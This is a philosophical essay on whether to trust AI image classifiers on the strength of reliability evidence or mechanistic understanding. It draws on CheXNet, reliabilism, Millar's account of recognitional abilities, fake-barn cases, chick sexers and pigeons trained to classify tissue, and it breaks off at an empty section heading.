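# Trusting an AI classifier's category judgements: reliability evidence or mechanistic understanding

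## What it means to trust a classifier's judgement

A classifier is a computer system that assigns each input, such as a photograph, an email or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of categories. There may be as few as two categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". Each assignment is a category judgement. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure has set. Nobody can tell from the weights alone why a network labelled one picture "cat" and another "fox".

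People are in a somewhat similar position. Someone who recognises a magpie at a glance may be unable to say which features she recognised it by, and her friends don't usually trust her judgement any less. The philosopher Alan Millar has built an account of knowledge around abilities of this kind. People disagree about whether to treat classifiers the same way. Some think a classifier can be relied on if it has proved reliable, while others think somebody must first understand how it recognises its categories.

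### A classifier for chest X-rays

A hospital might use a classifier to label each chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this sort in enough detail to serve as an example. The researchers started with a public collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, with disease labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. They used 98,637 images for training, 6,351 for validation and 420 for testing, with no patient in more than one set.

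During training, the network passes each image through 121 layers of arithmetic and outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of pneumonia. The penalty grows with the distance between *p* and the label. It is −*w*₊ log *p* if the label is "pneumonia" and −*w*₋ log(1 − *p*) otherwise. Pneumonia cases are scarce in the data, so *w*₊ is set larger than *w*₋ and errors on those cases are penalised more heavily. The procedure adjusts all the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats with the next sixteen images. No one specifies what pneumonia looks like, so the network can learn to use any regularity in the pixels that lowers the penalty.

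Rajpurkar and colleagues used the validation images to choose among successive versions of the network, and only the test images to evaluate the chosen version. Keeping the two sets separate matters because, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, choosing and evaluating a classifier on the same data tends to overestimate its accuracy. The success rate on fresh cases is an unbiased estimate of future accuracy, provided that the future cases come from the same source as the test cases. This condition often fails, so some researchers test classifiers on data from other sources. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on public images and then tested it on images from a Kuwaiti hospital that were not used in training or tuning.

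Four radiologists independently labelled the 420 images in CheXNet's test. The researchers scored each of the five sets of labels, including the network's, against the other four using F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that were correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of them reached 0.442. The test measured agreement among readers of X-rays, with no independent check on the patients' lungs.

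Once the classifier is in use, its weights stay fixed. The hospital chooses a threshold for *p*, and any value above it counts as "pneumonia". With a lower threshold, the classifier detects more patients who have pneumonia but also raises more false alarms.

For a classifier that labels patients "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", *accuracy* is the share of all its judgements that are right. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with pneumonia whom it labels correctly, and *specificity* is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it labels correctly. *Prevalence*, the share of patients who have pneumonia, is a property of the patients rather than the classifier. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and two hospitals each run the classifier on 1,000 patients.

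| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, labelled "pneumonia" | 45 | 270 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 5 | 30 |
| No pneumonia, cleared | 855 | 630 |
| No pneumonia, false alarm | 95 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of "pneumonia" labels that are right | 32% | 79% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, which is what a doctor with a positive result wants to know. It more than doubles from one hospital to the other, although the classifier is the same. Accuracy can also mislead when a disease is rare, as the manual for the statistics program MedCalc notes alongside its formula. At 5% prevalence, a program that printed "no pneumonia" for everybody would be 95% accurate without finding a single case. A claim that a classifier is reliable therefore needs to specify which judgements and which patients it covers.

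### Four grades of evidence

A hospital deciding whether to rely on the classifier could have four grades of evidence, which differ in how much they show about how it gets its answers.

The *track record* is the least revealing. It is the tally of right and wrong judgements in past tests and use. It would include results on the 420 test images and, if the hospital follows up its patients, results from its own wards.

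The next kind of test *alters the input and measures how the output changes*. Suppose an engineer takes an X-ray that the classifier labels "pneumonia", blacks out the small marker a technician left in the corner, and runs the image again. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the judgement depended on the marker. She can also cover the cloudy patch in the lung, change the brightness, or shift the image sideways.

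*Feature-level knowledge* is knowing which properties of the input a judgement depends on, without knowing how the classifier computes with them. Researchers can gain it by altering images or by making heatmaps. Rajpurkar and colleagues combined the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer into a map of the regions that weighed most in a judgement, and laid it over the X-ray. A bright area over the lower left lung indicates where the relevant features are, but not whether density, texture or an edge made the difference. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that such methods identify which inputs matter but not how the network uses them.

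The most revealing grade is *mechanistic understanding*, a causally tested account of the internal computation that leads from image to judgement. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and intervenes on them rather than just recording correlations. For the X-ray classifier, such an account might be that one group of units responds to haze, another responds to the outline of the lung, and a later layer combines the two. Researchers would then switch off the haze units and check whether *p* changes as the account predicts.

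Reliability evidence is all the evidence people can gather about a classifier without explaining its internal workings, so it includes experiments as well as accuracy on a test set. For example, an engineer can alter an X-ray, submit it and see whether the answer changes. She doesn't need access to the weights, but she learns something about the features the classifier uses that she could not have learned from a count of correct answers. Treating the choice as one between track record and mechanism leaves out this kind of evidence.

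Testing a classifier by altering X-rays has limits. The engineer can only test the alterations she thinks of, and a black square in the corner makes an X-ray unusual, so a change in *p* may be partly a response to that. More detailed evidence of how the classifier works would not make its track record redundant either. Even a complete account of how haze leads to the output "pneumonia" would leave open how often patients with hazy lungs have pneumonia, which somebody has to find out by counting patients.

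### Three questions inside one word

The question "Can the doctor trust this result?" may be about the patient, the doctor or the hospital, and arguments over classifiers often shift from one of these meanings to another.

There is the question whether the judgement is true. This patient has pneumonia or does not, and nobody's evidence alters that.

We can also ask whether the doctor is justified in believing the judgement, and whether she knows it to be true. Her belief could be true but unjustified, as when she guesses, or justified but false, as will sometimes happen with any good but imperfect classifier. Even a justified true belief is not always knowledge, as Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 with cases in which a well-supported belief is true only by luck. Suppose that the classifier has an excellent record, that it labels this X-ray "pneumonia" because of the marker in the corner, and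 that the patient happens to have pneumonia. The doctor's belief is true and based on good evidence, but it is doubtful whether she knows that the patient has pneumonia.

Whether the hospital should deploy the system is a separate question. The answer depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms, what the alternative is, and who answers for mistakes. At 5% prevalence in the table, fewer than a third of the positive labels are right, so no doctor should believe that a patient has pneumonia on the basis of the label alone. It could still be sensible to use the labels to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. It can also be sensible to believe a system's outputs but not to act on them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of software that forecasts crime to direct police patrols. People might trust its forecasts to be accurate and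 still not trust it to account for racial bias in its training data or for its own part in the over-policing of some neighbourhoods. He also observes that anyone handing over control should care about *which* cases a system gets wrong. If it fails on cases that humans find easy, there may always be something to gain from keeping a human in charge.

Some philosophers use "trust" only for agents who can take responsibility for what they do. Koskinen finds this notion in the literature on trust within science, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*. In that sense, a hospital could trust the classifier's makers but not the classifier. This report uses "trust" to mean reliance.

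### Opacity and justification

*Opacity* makes the question of justification hard. A system is opaque when people cannot follow or survey its steps from input to output. The term comes from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations, where he called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) rephrases this in terms of the steps of a justification. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them too fast, or she may have access but not enough time to check them all. Humphreys also had a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, for processes that a person could not come to know in full given the kind of being she is. Durán and Formanek read this as a practical limit set by finite time, space and mental capacity.

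A neural network is opaque in this sense even though every weight is open to inspection, as Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) makes plain. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the training procedure is transparent, to the point that beginners write their own versions of it as an exercise, but the trained network is not. Lipton holds that researchers know what the training procedure does but not why it works as well as it does, and that they cannot guarantee in advance that it will succeed on a new problem. Both views of training can be right, since it is possible to know every step of a procedure without knowing why it works.

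*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, which means that a belief resting on an opaque process can be justified. Alvin Goldman gave the view its classic form in 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reconstructs his argument, wishful thinking and guesswork produce unjustified beliefs, while perception and memory ordinarily produce justified ones, because they lead to truth more often. The required proportion of true beliefs is vague, but it must be well above half. "Mostly true" can cover only the beliefs the process has actually produced, or also those it would produce in other possible circumstances. The X-ray classifier would need a good record on the first reading and a standing tendency to be right on the second.

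Reliabilism is a form of *externalism*, the view that the facts that justify a belief need not be accessible to the believer. The most common version of *internalism* holds that the believer must be able to become aware of those facts by reflection. The standard test case is Laurence BonJour's example of Norman the clairvoyant, which Littlejohn's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* (2025), discusses. Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. One day it gives him the true belief that the President is in New York. BonJour held that Norman's belief is not justified. Some externalists answer that it is, while others add a condition beyond reliability that Norman fails to meet.

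This disagreement doesn't match the dispute about classifiers, because internalists need not demand mechanistic understanding. Internalism requires that a doctor's grounds for trusting a classifier be available to her. Norman's counterpart would be a doctor who follows a classifier without having heard anything about it. A doctor who has read the test results has a reason she can state and examine, and an internalist can accept it as a reason even though it contains nothing about the network's insides. Whether such grounds are good enough is a further question. Externalists face a version of it too, because a hospital that wants to deploy only reliable systems needs some way of telling which ones are reliable.

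### The two positions

Defenders of reliability evidence argue that a doctor needs true judgements from the classifier, and that this evidence shows whether it gives them for patients like hers. On this view, facts about its internal workings matter only so far as they bear on how often and where it will be right, and people can investigate that directly by checking more cases, in more hospitals, with altered images. Requiring mechanistic understanding as well would mean withholding a proven aid from patients for the sake of a theory that may never be complete. Lipton observed early on that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. He stated this only as a conditional, and went on to list other things people might mean by trust. Durán and Formanek defend a related claim about computer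 simulations outright. Their computational reliabilism holds that researchers may be justified in believing the results of an opaque process when external indicators show that it is reliable.

The argument for mechanistic understanding starts from the fact that tests cover particular cases, while a deployed classifier will face new ones. Two classifiers can give identical answers on every test image even though one responds to inflamed lung and the other to something that merely accompanied pneumonia in the hospitals that supplied the data. Their answers will diverge when that feature no longer accompanies pneumonia, and no one can list in advance all the ways this might happen. Barez and colleagues make the general point that behavioural tests cannot identify whether a network has the mechanism its users want, and they count guarantees that must hold beyond the tested range of inputs among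 the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed. If a hospital knows how its classifier gets from image to verdict, it can find out which of the two it has before any patient is harmed. With only a test score, it has to rely on future patients resembling past ones without knowing which resemblances matter.

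## Recognising a kind of thing without knowing how one does it

A birdwatcher who identifies a quetzal at a glance also depends on new birds resembling earlier ones, and she may be no better than the hospital at saying which resemblances matter. Few people would deny that she knows a quetzal when she sees one. Alan Millar defends this view in *Knowing by Perceiving* (2019). He argues that a person can know what kind of thing she is looking at without knowing how she tells, and even without having a reason to offer.

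### Millar's account

A recognitional ability is an ability to recognise things of some sort as being of that sort from how they appear to one of the senses. This is roughly the definition in Millar's *Recognitional Abilities and Knowing What One Sees* (2024). Phillips (2019), in his review of *Knowing by Perceiving*, gives the example of Ximena, who can recognise a bird as a quetzal from its colourful look. The bird simply strikes her as a quetzal, without her reasoning about its plumage. In a passage quoted in Byrne's (2021) review of the same book, Millar says that a thing's appearance, not a belief about its appearance, cues recognition.

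Millar holds that people exercise an ability only when they succeed. If Ximena mistakes a painted model for a quetzal, she has tried and failed to exercise her ability to recognise quetzals, rather than exercised it badly, which is how Roessler describes such mistakes in *Perception, knowledge, and reflection*. So whenever she does exercise the ability, she knows that the bird is a quetzal, but she may not be able to tell whether she has exercised it, since the model may look exactly like the bird.

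On Millar's view, having an ability requires succeeding reliably, so a single success doesn't show that somebody has it. His example is an apprentice gardener who correctly calls a rose a rose, but might as easily have said the same of a peony. The apprentice doesn't know that the flower is a rose, because he has no general ability to recognise roses. For difficult feats, Millar says, the ability is really an ability to succeed at a suitably high rate. Roger Federer had that ability with aces, even in the points where his opponent returned the serve. Reliability also doesn't have to extend to every situation. Byrne notes that a novice who can recognise a robin only in its most typical pose still has an ability to recognise robins, though an expert can recognise them in many more positions.

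Ximena also needs suitable circumstances, which Phillips says include good light and no salient decoys. Poor light can hide the look of the bird, while decoys leave the look intact but make it a bad guide. Millar uses the example of soap made to look like lemons. Somebody who recognises a lemon by its look needs to be in a place where only lemons look like that, but she doesn't need to know that she is. Byrne finds this convincing, and takes the essential reason to be that if recognising a lemon always required first knowing that there were no fake lemons about, that knowledge would itself have to come from recognising things, so nobody could ever start.

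In the most contentious part of his account, Millar argues that a belief is justified only when somebody holds it for an adequate reason, and that a fact can be her reason only if she knows it. Knowledge therefore comes before justification. Ximena can know that the bird is a quetzal without basing this on any other belief. Phillips reports that Millar still regards her judgement as a rational response to the world, because she is responding to the quetzal itself. If she were hallucinating, her judgement might be reasonable, but only because things would seem to her just as they do when she sees a quetzal.

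If someone asks Ximena how she knows the bird is a quetzal, she can usually say that she sees it is one. Millar thinks that she knows this through a second recognitional ability, one for telling what she is seeing. Roessler doubts that this ability exists. He points out that a chaffinch has a distinctive look, but that things have no distinctive look when she is the one seeing them. He prefers to say that people who can recognise chaffinches are already implicitly aware of how they know. On either view, Ximena's answer leaves out which features she used.

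Millar treats the reading of signs separately. Somebody who sees marks on a path may know that deer have passed without seeing any deer. Millar argues that people usually learn to tell this from the marks first, and come to know afterwards that marks like these almost always come from deer. He grants that they sometimes do rely on such a generalisation as a premise, for instance when they have just read it in a book.

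### How much the account explains

Phillips would have liked to hear more about how a recognitional ability explains knowledge. Millar gives no reductive account of these abilities and says readers should not expect one, but he maintains that citing the ability is still an informative way to explain someone's knowledge.

This complaint recalls Molière's doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that Ximena knows the bird is a quetzal because she exercised her ability to know quetzals sounds much the same. Millar raised the comparison himself, and Roessler sets out Millar's reply that a recognitional ability has a structure. Recognising a chaffinch, for example, involves responding to its shape, its size and the way it moves. In a passage that Byrne quotes, Millar adds that we know perfectly well what such abilities are and how to test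 whether people have them.

Byrne accepts this, but he isn't sure how much it explains about perceptual knowledge. He compares it with the ability to land an airliner. A trainee might land safely by luck before she has the ability, so it is informative to say that an experienced pilot landed safely because she has it. Recognition is different because, on Millar's view, a person can recognise a robin only by exercising the ability to recognise robins. Byrne suggests replacing that ability with a more modest one, the ability to *judge correctly* that things are robins from their look. The apprentice gardener lacks the corresponding ability for roses because he could easily have been wrong, and this explains why he doesn't know.

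The difficulty is clearer with colours than with robins. Robins share a recognisable combination of features, so we can at least say what the ability to recognise them responds to. But when somebody recognises by sight that a thing is scarlet, the relevant look is just scarlet. Byrne accepts that this person exercises a recognitional ability "in some thin sense", but says that saying so doesn't tell us much.

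Phillips and Byrne have a good case if the aim is to understand how perception produces knowledge. "She can tell quetzals by their look" explains her judgement a little, since it rules out luck and hearsay, but it doesn't explain the processing in her eyes and brain. Whether anyone may credit her with knowledge before that processing is understood is a separate question, and Millar's remark about testing helps him there. Without a theory of vision, her friends can test her by showing her birds in different light and at different distances, mixing in similar species, and counting her mistakes.

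### Painted mules and false barns

Each test of this sort is done in a particular place, and an ability that works there may fail elsewhere. Two famous examples from philosophy are relevant here.

The first comes from Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970). You take your son to the zoo, see several zebras in a pen marked "Zebras", and tell him what they are. Most people would say that you know they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly disguised, but Dretske denies that you know this second fact, even if you think the trick very unlikely. Disguised mules would look the same, and you have presumably not spoken to the zoo authorities or examined the animals closely.

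A sceptic would argue that being a zebra entails not being a disguised mule, that you don't know the animals are not disguised mules, and that you therefore don't know they are zebras. Dretske accepts both premises but rejects the principle that connects them to the conclusion, which is that you don't know a claim if you don't know something that you know follows from it. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and Dretske himself calls his thesis counterintuitive. Its appeal as an account of recognition is that you can know zebras by sight without being able to detect every possible fake.

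Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, uses an example usually credited to Carl Ginet to show how surroundings can affect whether we say someone knows something. Henry is driving through the country and correctly identifies a barn. He has excellent eyesight, a clear view and plenty of time, and most people would say he knows it is a barn. Now suppose that, unknown to Henry, he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn facades that travellers always mistake for barns, and by chance he is looking at a real one. In that case, many people want to withdraw the claim that he knows.

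In both versions, Henry's belief is true, his evidence is the same, and a real barn causes the belief in the same way. Goldman concludes that the difference lies in what else Henry might have been looking at. He proposes that to know something is true, a person must be able to distinguish the actual situation from any *relevant* situation in which it is false. It was always possible that Henry was looking at a fake, but the false barns make that possibility relevant.

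Goldman applies the same idea to Sam, who sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy. Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. If Sam regularly identifies the twins correctly, he has some way of telling them apart, and may know that this is Judy even though he has no idea what cues he uses. If he would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he doesn't know that this is Judy.

It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asks whether Henry would still know if the only false barns were in Sweden, or if a single one had stood there once and none existed now. He leans towards the view that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle such questions, though he notes that people are more inclined to take an alternative seriously when it is likely in the circumstances. Not everybody agrees that Henry lacks knowledge. Ernest Sosa, for instance, grants him a basic sort of knowledge even among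 the false barns, because he reaches the truth through a properly working competence.

David Armstrong compared a believer to a thermometer, and thought that being reliable only in a certain sort of environment is not a conclusive objection to either. Stine (1976) quotes the remark and applies it to the zebra at the zoo. If this is right, an ability to recognise barns is always an ability to recognise them in some range of places. A complete account of how Henry's brain recognises barns would be the same whether his district contained only real barns or also fakes, so someone would have to look at the barns to learn whether he can be relied on there.

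### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Henry can clearly see a barn, but other critics of reliabilism have described people who have reliable powers without seeing anything relevant or having any reason to trust those powers. If such people lack knowledge, Millar's claim that one can know without having a reason needs some defence.

The best-known case is BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, with his true belief about where the President is. BonJour's argument, published in 1980, has roughly these steps:

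1. Norman's belief is reliably produced, but he has no evidence for it, and none for or against his having the power that produced it.
2. From Norman's own point of view the belief is therefore no better than a hunch, and it is irrational of him to accept it.
3. A belief that it is irrational to accept is not justified, and so is not knowledge.
4. A belief can therefore come from a reliable process and be neither justified nor known.

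The usual first reply is that reliability suffices only if the believer has no *defeaters*, meaning evidence that undermines the belief. BonJour anticipated this reply and described three other clairvoyants, each of whom has a defeater. Samantha has a great deal of evidence that the President is in Washington, Casper has checked his own power and found it wrong every time, and Maud has strong scientific evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. A reliabilist can say that none of the three knows. But the no-defeater condition doesn't exclude Norman, because he has no such evidence.

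Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have a defeater. Norman should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed unexplained beliefs of his turning out to be true. He has noticed none, so he should conclude that he has no such power. This is plausible if Norman is an adult in a world like ours, but less clearly so if he gained the power this morning or is a small child who has never wondered where beliefs come from.

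In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think the corresponding thought. Truetemp finds himself believing, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he has such thoughts and never checks them against a thermometer. Lehrer argues that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, because knowledge also requires recognising that the information is correct. Reliabilists reject this requirement, objecting that young children and animals seem to know a good deal about their surroundings without having any view about whether their information is correct.

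Another reply is that the origin of the power matters. Jack Lyons argues that perceptual beliefs are justified without further evidence when they come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as human vision did. A surgeon implanted Truetemp's device, and Norman's power has no known history. The reply gains support from an imagined species whose members all develop clairvoyance in infancy, as we develop sight. Many people would say that these creatures know where things are. But history can also seem irrelevant. If lightning struck a swamp and by accident produced an exact copy of Ximena, the copy would identify quetzals just as well from the first day, and it is at least odd to say that she wouldn't know them until she had a history.

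John Greco and others require instead that an ability be *integrated* with the rest of a person's thinking. Truetemp's thoughts about temperature occur to him unprompted, and nothing else he believes affects them. If he began to notice these thoughts, compared them with thermometer readings, and learned to disregard them when he had a fever, it would be much more natural to say that he knows the temperature. But he would also have evidence of the device's track record, which is the kind of reason that BonJour and Lehrer thought he lacked. It is therefore hard to tell whether the integration or the evidence makes the difference.

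Other philosophers think Truetemp lacks conscious awareness of things and their qualities. Sylvan argues against this view in *Non-Epistemic Perception as Technology*, partly with examples of hidden shapes. If a square covers part of a circle, people can see that a whole circle is there, although part of its outline is hidden. Sylvan takes this to be recognition, and thinks recognition can ground a person's knowledge even if it doesn't serve as her reason. A similar idea gives Millar a way to distinguish Ximena from Norman and Truetemp. All three lack an argument for what they believe, but only Ximena has an appearance to judge by.

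I think the intuition about Norman and Truetemp also arises partly because nobody has ever checked their answers. In real life, people with skills they can't explain usually have a long history of being corrected, and this history is unusually well documented for chick sexers.

### How chick sexers tell

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males on the first day, since males lay no eggs and cost money to feed, but the comb doesn't reveal a chick's sex until about a month later. In the 1920s, Japanese specialists learned to tell the sexes apart by a tiny structure in the chick's vent, and schools soon opened to teach the method. Philosophers became interested because the experts are said to have no idea how they do it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes a sexer who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

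The best evidence about what sexers can say comes from *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987). The researchers watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and found that he looked at each one for about half a second. They then asked him to circle the critical area in each of 18 photographs, which he could do. They noticed that the small swelling in the circled areas, which sexers call the bead, was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

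Biederman and Shiffrar also interviewed five professional chick sexers who had worked full time for an average of 24 years. They said they looked for the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". They also said they matched chicks to "types", but one counted 45 types for each sex, while another had heard that there were over a thousand. None of them remembered being taught with a simple diagram. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results. Their average estimate was that it took 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and they thought it took some years to learn the rarest types.

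To find out how much of the skill the shape of the bead could explain, the researchers gave the 18 photographs to people with no experience. One group then spent about a minute reading a single page that told them where to look and what shapes to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. A second group, without instructions, went from 59% to 54%. The five professionals scored 72% on the same photographs.

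The professionals scored below the 99% they reported exceeding at work, partly because the photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types. Weighting the results by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed beginners' to 90%. At work, sexers can also press on the bead to see how its shape changes. All five professionals misjudged one female whose bead looked convex because of the angle of the photograph. Biederman and Shiffrar don't claim that a minute's reading makes anyone a professional, and they note that handling the chicks also takes considerable skill.

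The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the averages. Before instruction, the beginners' and professionals' scores across the photographs correlated at 0.21. Afterwards they correlated at 0.82, so the two groups were finding the same photographs hard. This suggests that professionals use the shape of the bead too, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers changed what the beginners knew and did not alter the photographs to see how the professionals would respond. They suspect that professionals fall back on matching types when the shape is unclear.

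The popular story is partly wrong, because sexers could say where they looked and roughly what they looked for, and the researchers turned this into a rule that anyone can learn. Horsey suspects that other skills which feel like seeing the whole at once also depend on separate cues. He compares them with reading, where people feel they recognise whole words at a glance. But when asked whether a word names a flower, readers often accept "rows", which suggests they are converting letters into sounds without noticing.

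Hatcheries could tell how good a sexer was without knowing anything about beads. They kept careful records because they paid sexers by the number of birds they got right. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97% accurate would have lost money. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its organs.

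Birdwatchers have less opportunity to check. Experienced ones can identify a species by its "jizz", the overall impression it gives, when the bird is too far away to make out individual features. Horsey says that these identifications are reliable but that birdwatchers generally want some objective confirmation. He describes a crowd gathering to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed close by, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

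### Pigeons and breast tissue

Pigeons are a useful comparison because they can't explain their judgements at all. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues describe training pigeons to sort medical images. In the main experiment, a bird saw a magnified image of stained breast tissue on a touchscreen, pecked at it several times, and then pecked a blue or yellow button, one colour for benign and the other for malignant. A correct answer earned a food pellet. After a wrong answer, the same image came back until the bird got it right.

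There were 48 images at each of three magnifications, and half were malignant. The researchers trained each bird on 24 of each 48 and held back the rest. Four pigeons worked with full-colour images, starting at the lowest magnification, and their accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 85% in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in the held-back images. Any answer to these earned food, so the birds couldn't learn the right answers during the test.

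Further groups of four pigeons tried two tasks with breast X-rays. One was to detect microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer, and the other was to tell malignant masses from benign ones. Each bird trained on 20 images and was then tested on 20 others.

| Task | Familiar images, day 1 | New images, day 1 | Familiar images, next 4 days | New images, next 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
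| Breast tissue, full colour | 87% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Microcalcifications | 83% | 69% | 84% | 72% |
| Masses | 71% | 50% | 74% | 44% |

What the pigeons learned about tissue carried over almost completely to new images. Their training on microcalcifications carried over less well, but they still did clearly better than chance. After nearly 12 weeks of training on masses, two birds had reached about 80% and the other two about 60%, but on new images even the best did no better than chance. Levenson and colleagues conclude that the birds had memorised the pictures, which is quite possible, since earlier experiments had shown that pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images. Radiologists scored about 80% on the masses, so the images did contain information that could be used to classify them.

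The two best birds in the masses task came close to the training accuracy of the birds in the tissue task. They took much longer to get there, which might have raised suspicion, but their scores looked like evidence of the same kind of achievement. Only the tests with new images showed that the birds in the tissue task had learned to sort tissue, while those in the masses task had memorised the pictures.

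The malignant samples tended to be darker, so the pigeons might have learned to recognise only that. To test this, Levenson and colleagues trained four other pigeons on images in a single purplish hue, with brightness and contrast evened out by hand. These birds also reached 85% in training, but only about 70% on new images. Colour and brightness evidently helped, but the birds could also use shape or texture. The birds' mistakes also made sense. For example, they often misclassified a benign sample that was so densely packed with cells that it resembled a sheet of cancer.

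The most quoted result is the 0.99 scored by a "flock", which the researchers created by adding up the votes of the four birds trained on single-hue images. Individually, the birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85. These scores are areas under a curve, which measure how well the votes rank malignant images above benign ones, not percentages of correct answers, although the paper's discussion refers to 99% accuracy. The birds had also trained on all 48 images by then, so the score doesn't show how a flock would do on new ones. The experiments used very few birds, and a pathologist had chosen relatively straightforward tissue samples from one medical centre. An accuracy of 85% on such samples is weak evidence of how pigeons would do with a hospital's ordinary cases.

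Even with a much better record, a pigeon would lack Ximena's ability. Exercising a recognitional ability, in Millar's sense, involves applying a concept, and a pigeon presumably has no concept of cancer. It can sort the images without knowing that any of them shows a malignant tumour, and a similar doubt arises about machines.

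## From the recogniser's knowledge to the user's trust

If a hospital used Levenson's pigeons to classify tissue samples, patients would want the pathologist who acted on the birds' responses to have good grounds for doing so, whether or not the birds had a concept of cancer. Millar's account is about what the recogniser knows, so anyone who uses it to defend classifiers must also show how that knowledge bears on what another person may rely on.

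The argument might run as follows:

1. Someone who exercises a recognitional ability knows what kind of thing is in front of her, even if she has no insight into how the ability works.
2. Some classifiers have an ability of this sort, or something that does the same work.
3. A user can learn from reliability evidence that a particular classifier has it.
4. So the user may rely on that classifier's judgements without understanding how it reaches them.

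This is a reconstruction and shouldn't be attributed to any particular philosopher, but anyone who points out that radiologists can't fully explain their judgements either is probably relying on something similar.

The argument isn't valid as it stands, because the first premise is about a person's own ability and the conclusion is about someone who relies on an ability she doesn't have. Ximena knows that the bird is a quetzal, but a stranger who overhears her has so far only heard the word "quetzal". The argument needs another premise about the stranger, and it is hard to say what that premise should be. The third premise depends on how much tests can show, and I will assume for now that they can sometimes show enough.

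### Recognising and discriminating

A smoke alarm discriminates between smoky and clear air just by responding differently to them, but recognising smoke takes more. On Millar's conception, people exercise a recognitional ability only in coming to know that a thing is of some kind, so anything that can't know things can't have such an ability. CheXNet therefore recognises pneumonia only if it knows that a patient has pneumonia, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

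The network produces a number that people chose to call the probability of pneumonia. If they renamed it "A", the network would run exactly as before. Nothing in its training connected the number with infection, coughing or antibiotics. A student who could sort X-rays into two piles but knew nothing else about pneumonia would hardly have the concept. Recent models that can discuss pneumonia as well as label X-rays are a harder case. They connect the word with much else, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for having a concept.

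Crediting the network with beliefs is also odd. If the hospital lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the label on an X-ray that the network scored at 0.45 changes from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia", although nothing in the network has changed. And recognitional abilities, as Millar describes them, depend on how things appear to one of the senses. Whether anything appears to a network is a question about machine consciousness, and a radiology department has to decide whether to trust the classifier before that question is settled.

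The second premise allows for this, since it says a classifier might instead have something that serves the same purpose. Ernest Sosa's account of intellectual faculties is more permissive than Millar's. Mattey explains in *Virtue Epistemology* that Sosa identifies a faculty by what it enables its possessor to achieve, whatever underlying properties make this possible. A basketball and a bicycle tyre can both roll down a slope, although they have different shapes. Similarly, a radiologist and a network might share the ability to tell whether lungs have pneumonia, even if their inner workings are nothing alike. Sosa requires a faculty to yield mostly truths in a certain field and in ordinary surroundings. He rules out fields narrowed just to make the faculty look reliable, so a classifier that did well only on one hospital's portable scanner in winter would not qualify.

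Sosa's faculties still produce beliefs, whereas a classifier produces labels. This does not matter to the user, who wanted only the right label, but it weakens the argument. If the classifier only sorts, nobody knows anything about the patient until a person reads the label, and the premise about recognisers who know without insight no longer applies to anyone involved. The premise can still be used to answer the objection that a judgement nobody can explain is never a fit source of knowledge, but it gives no positive reason to believe what this classifier's label indicates.

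### When the label is only an indication

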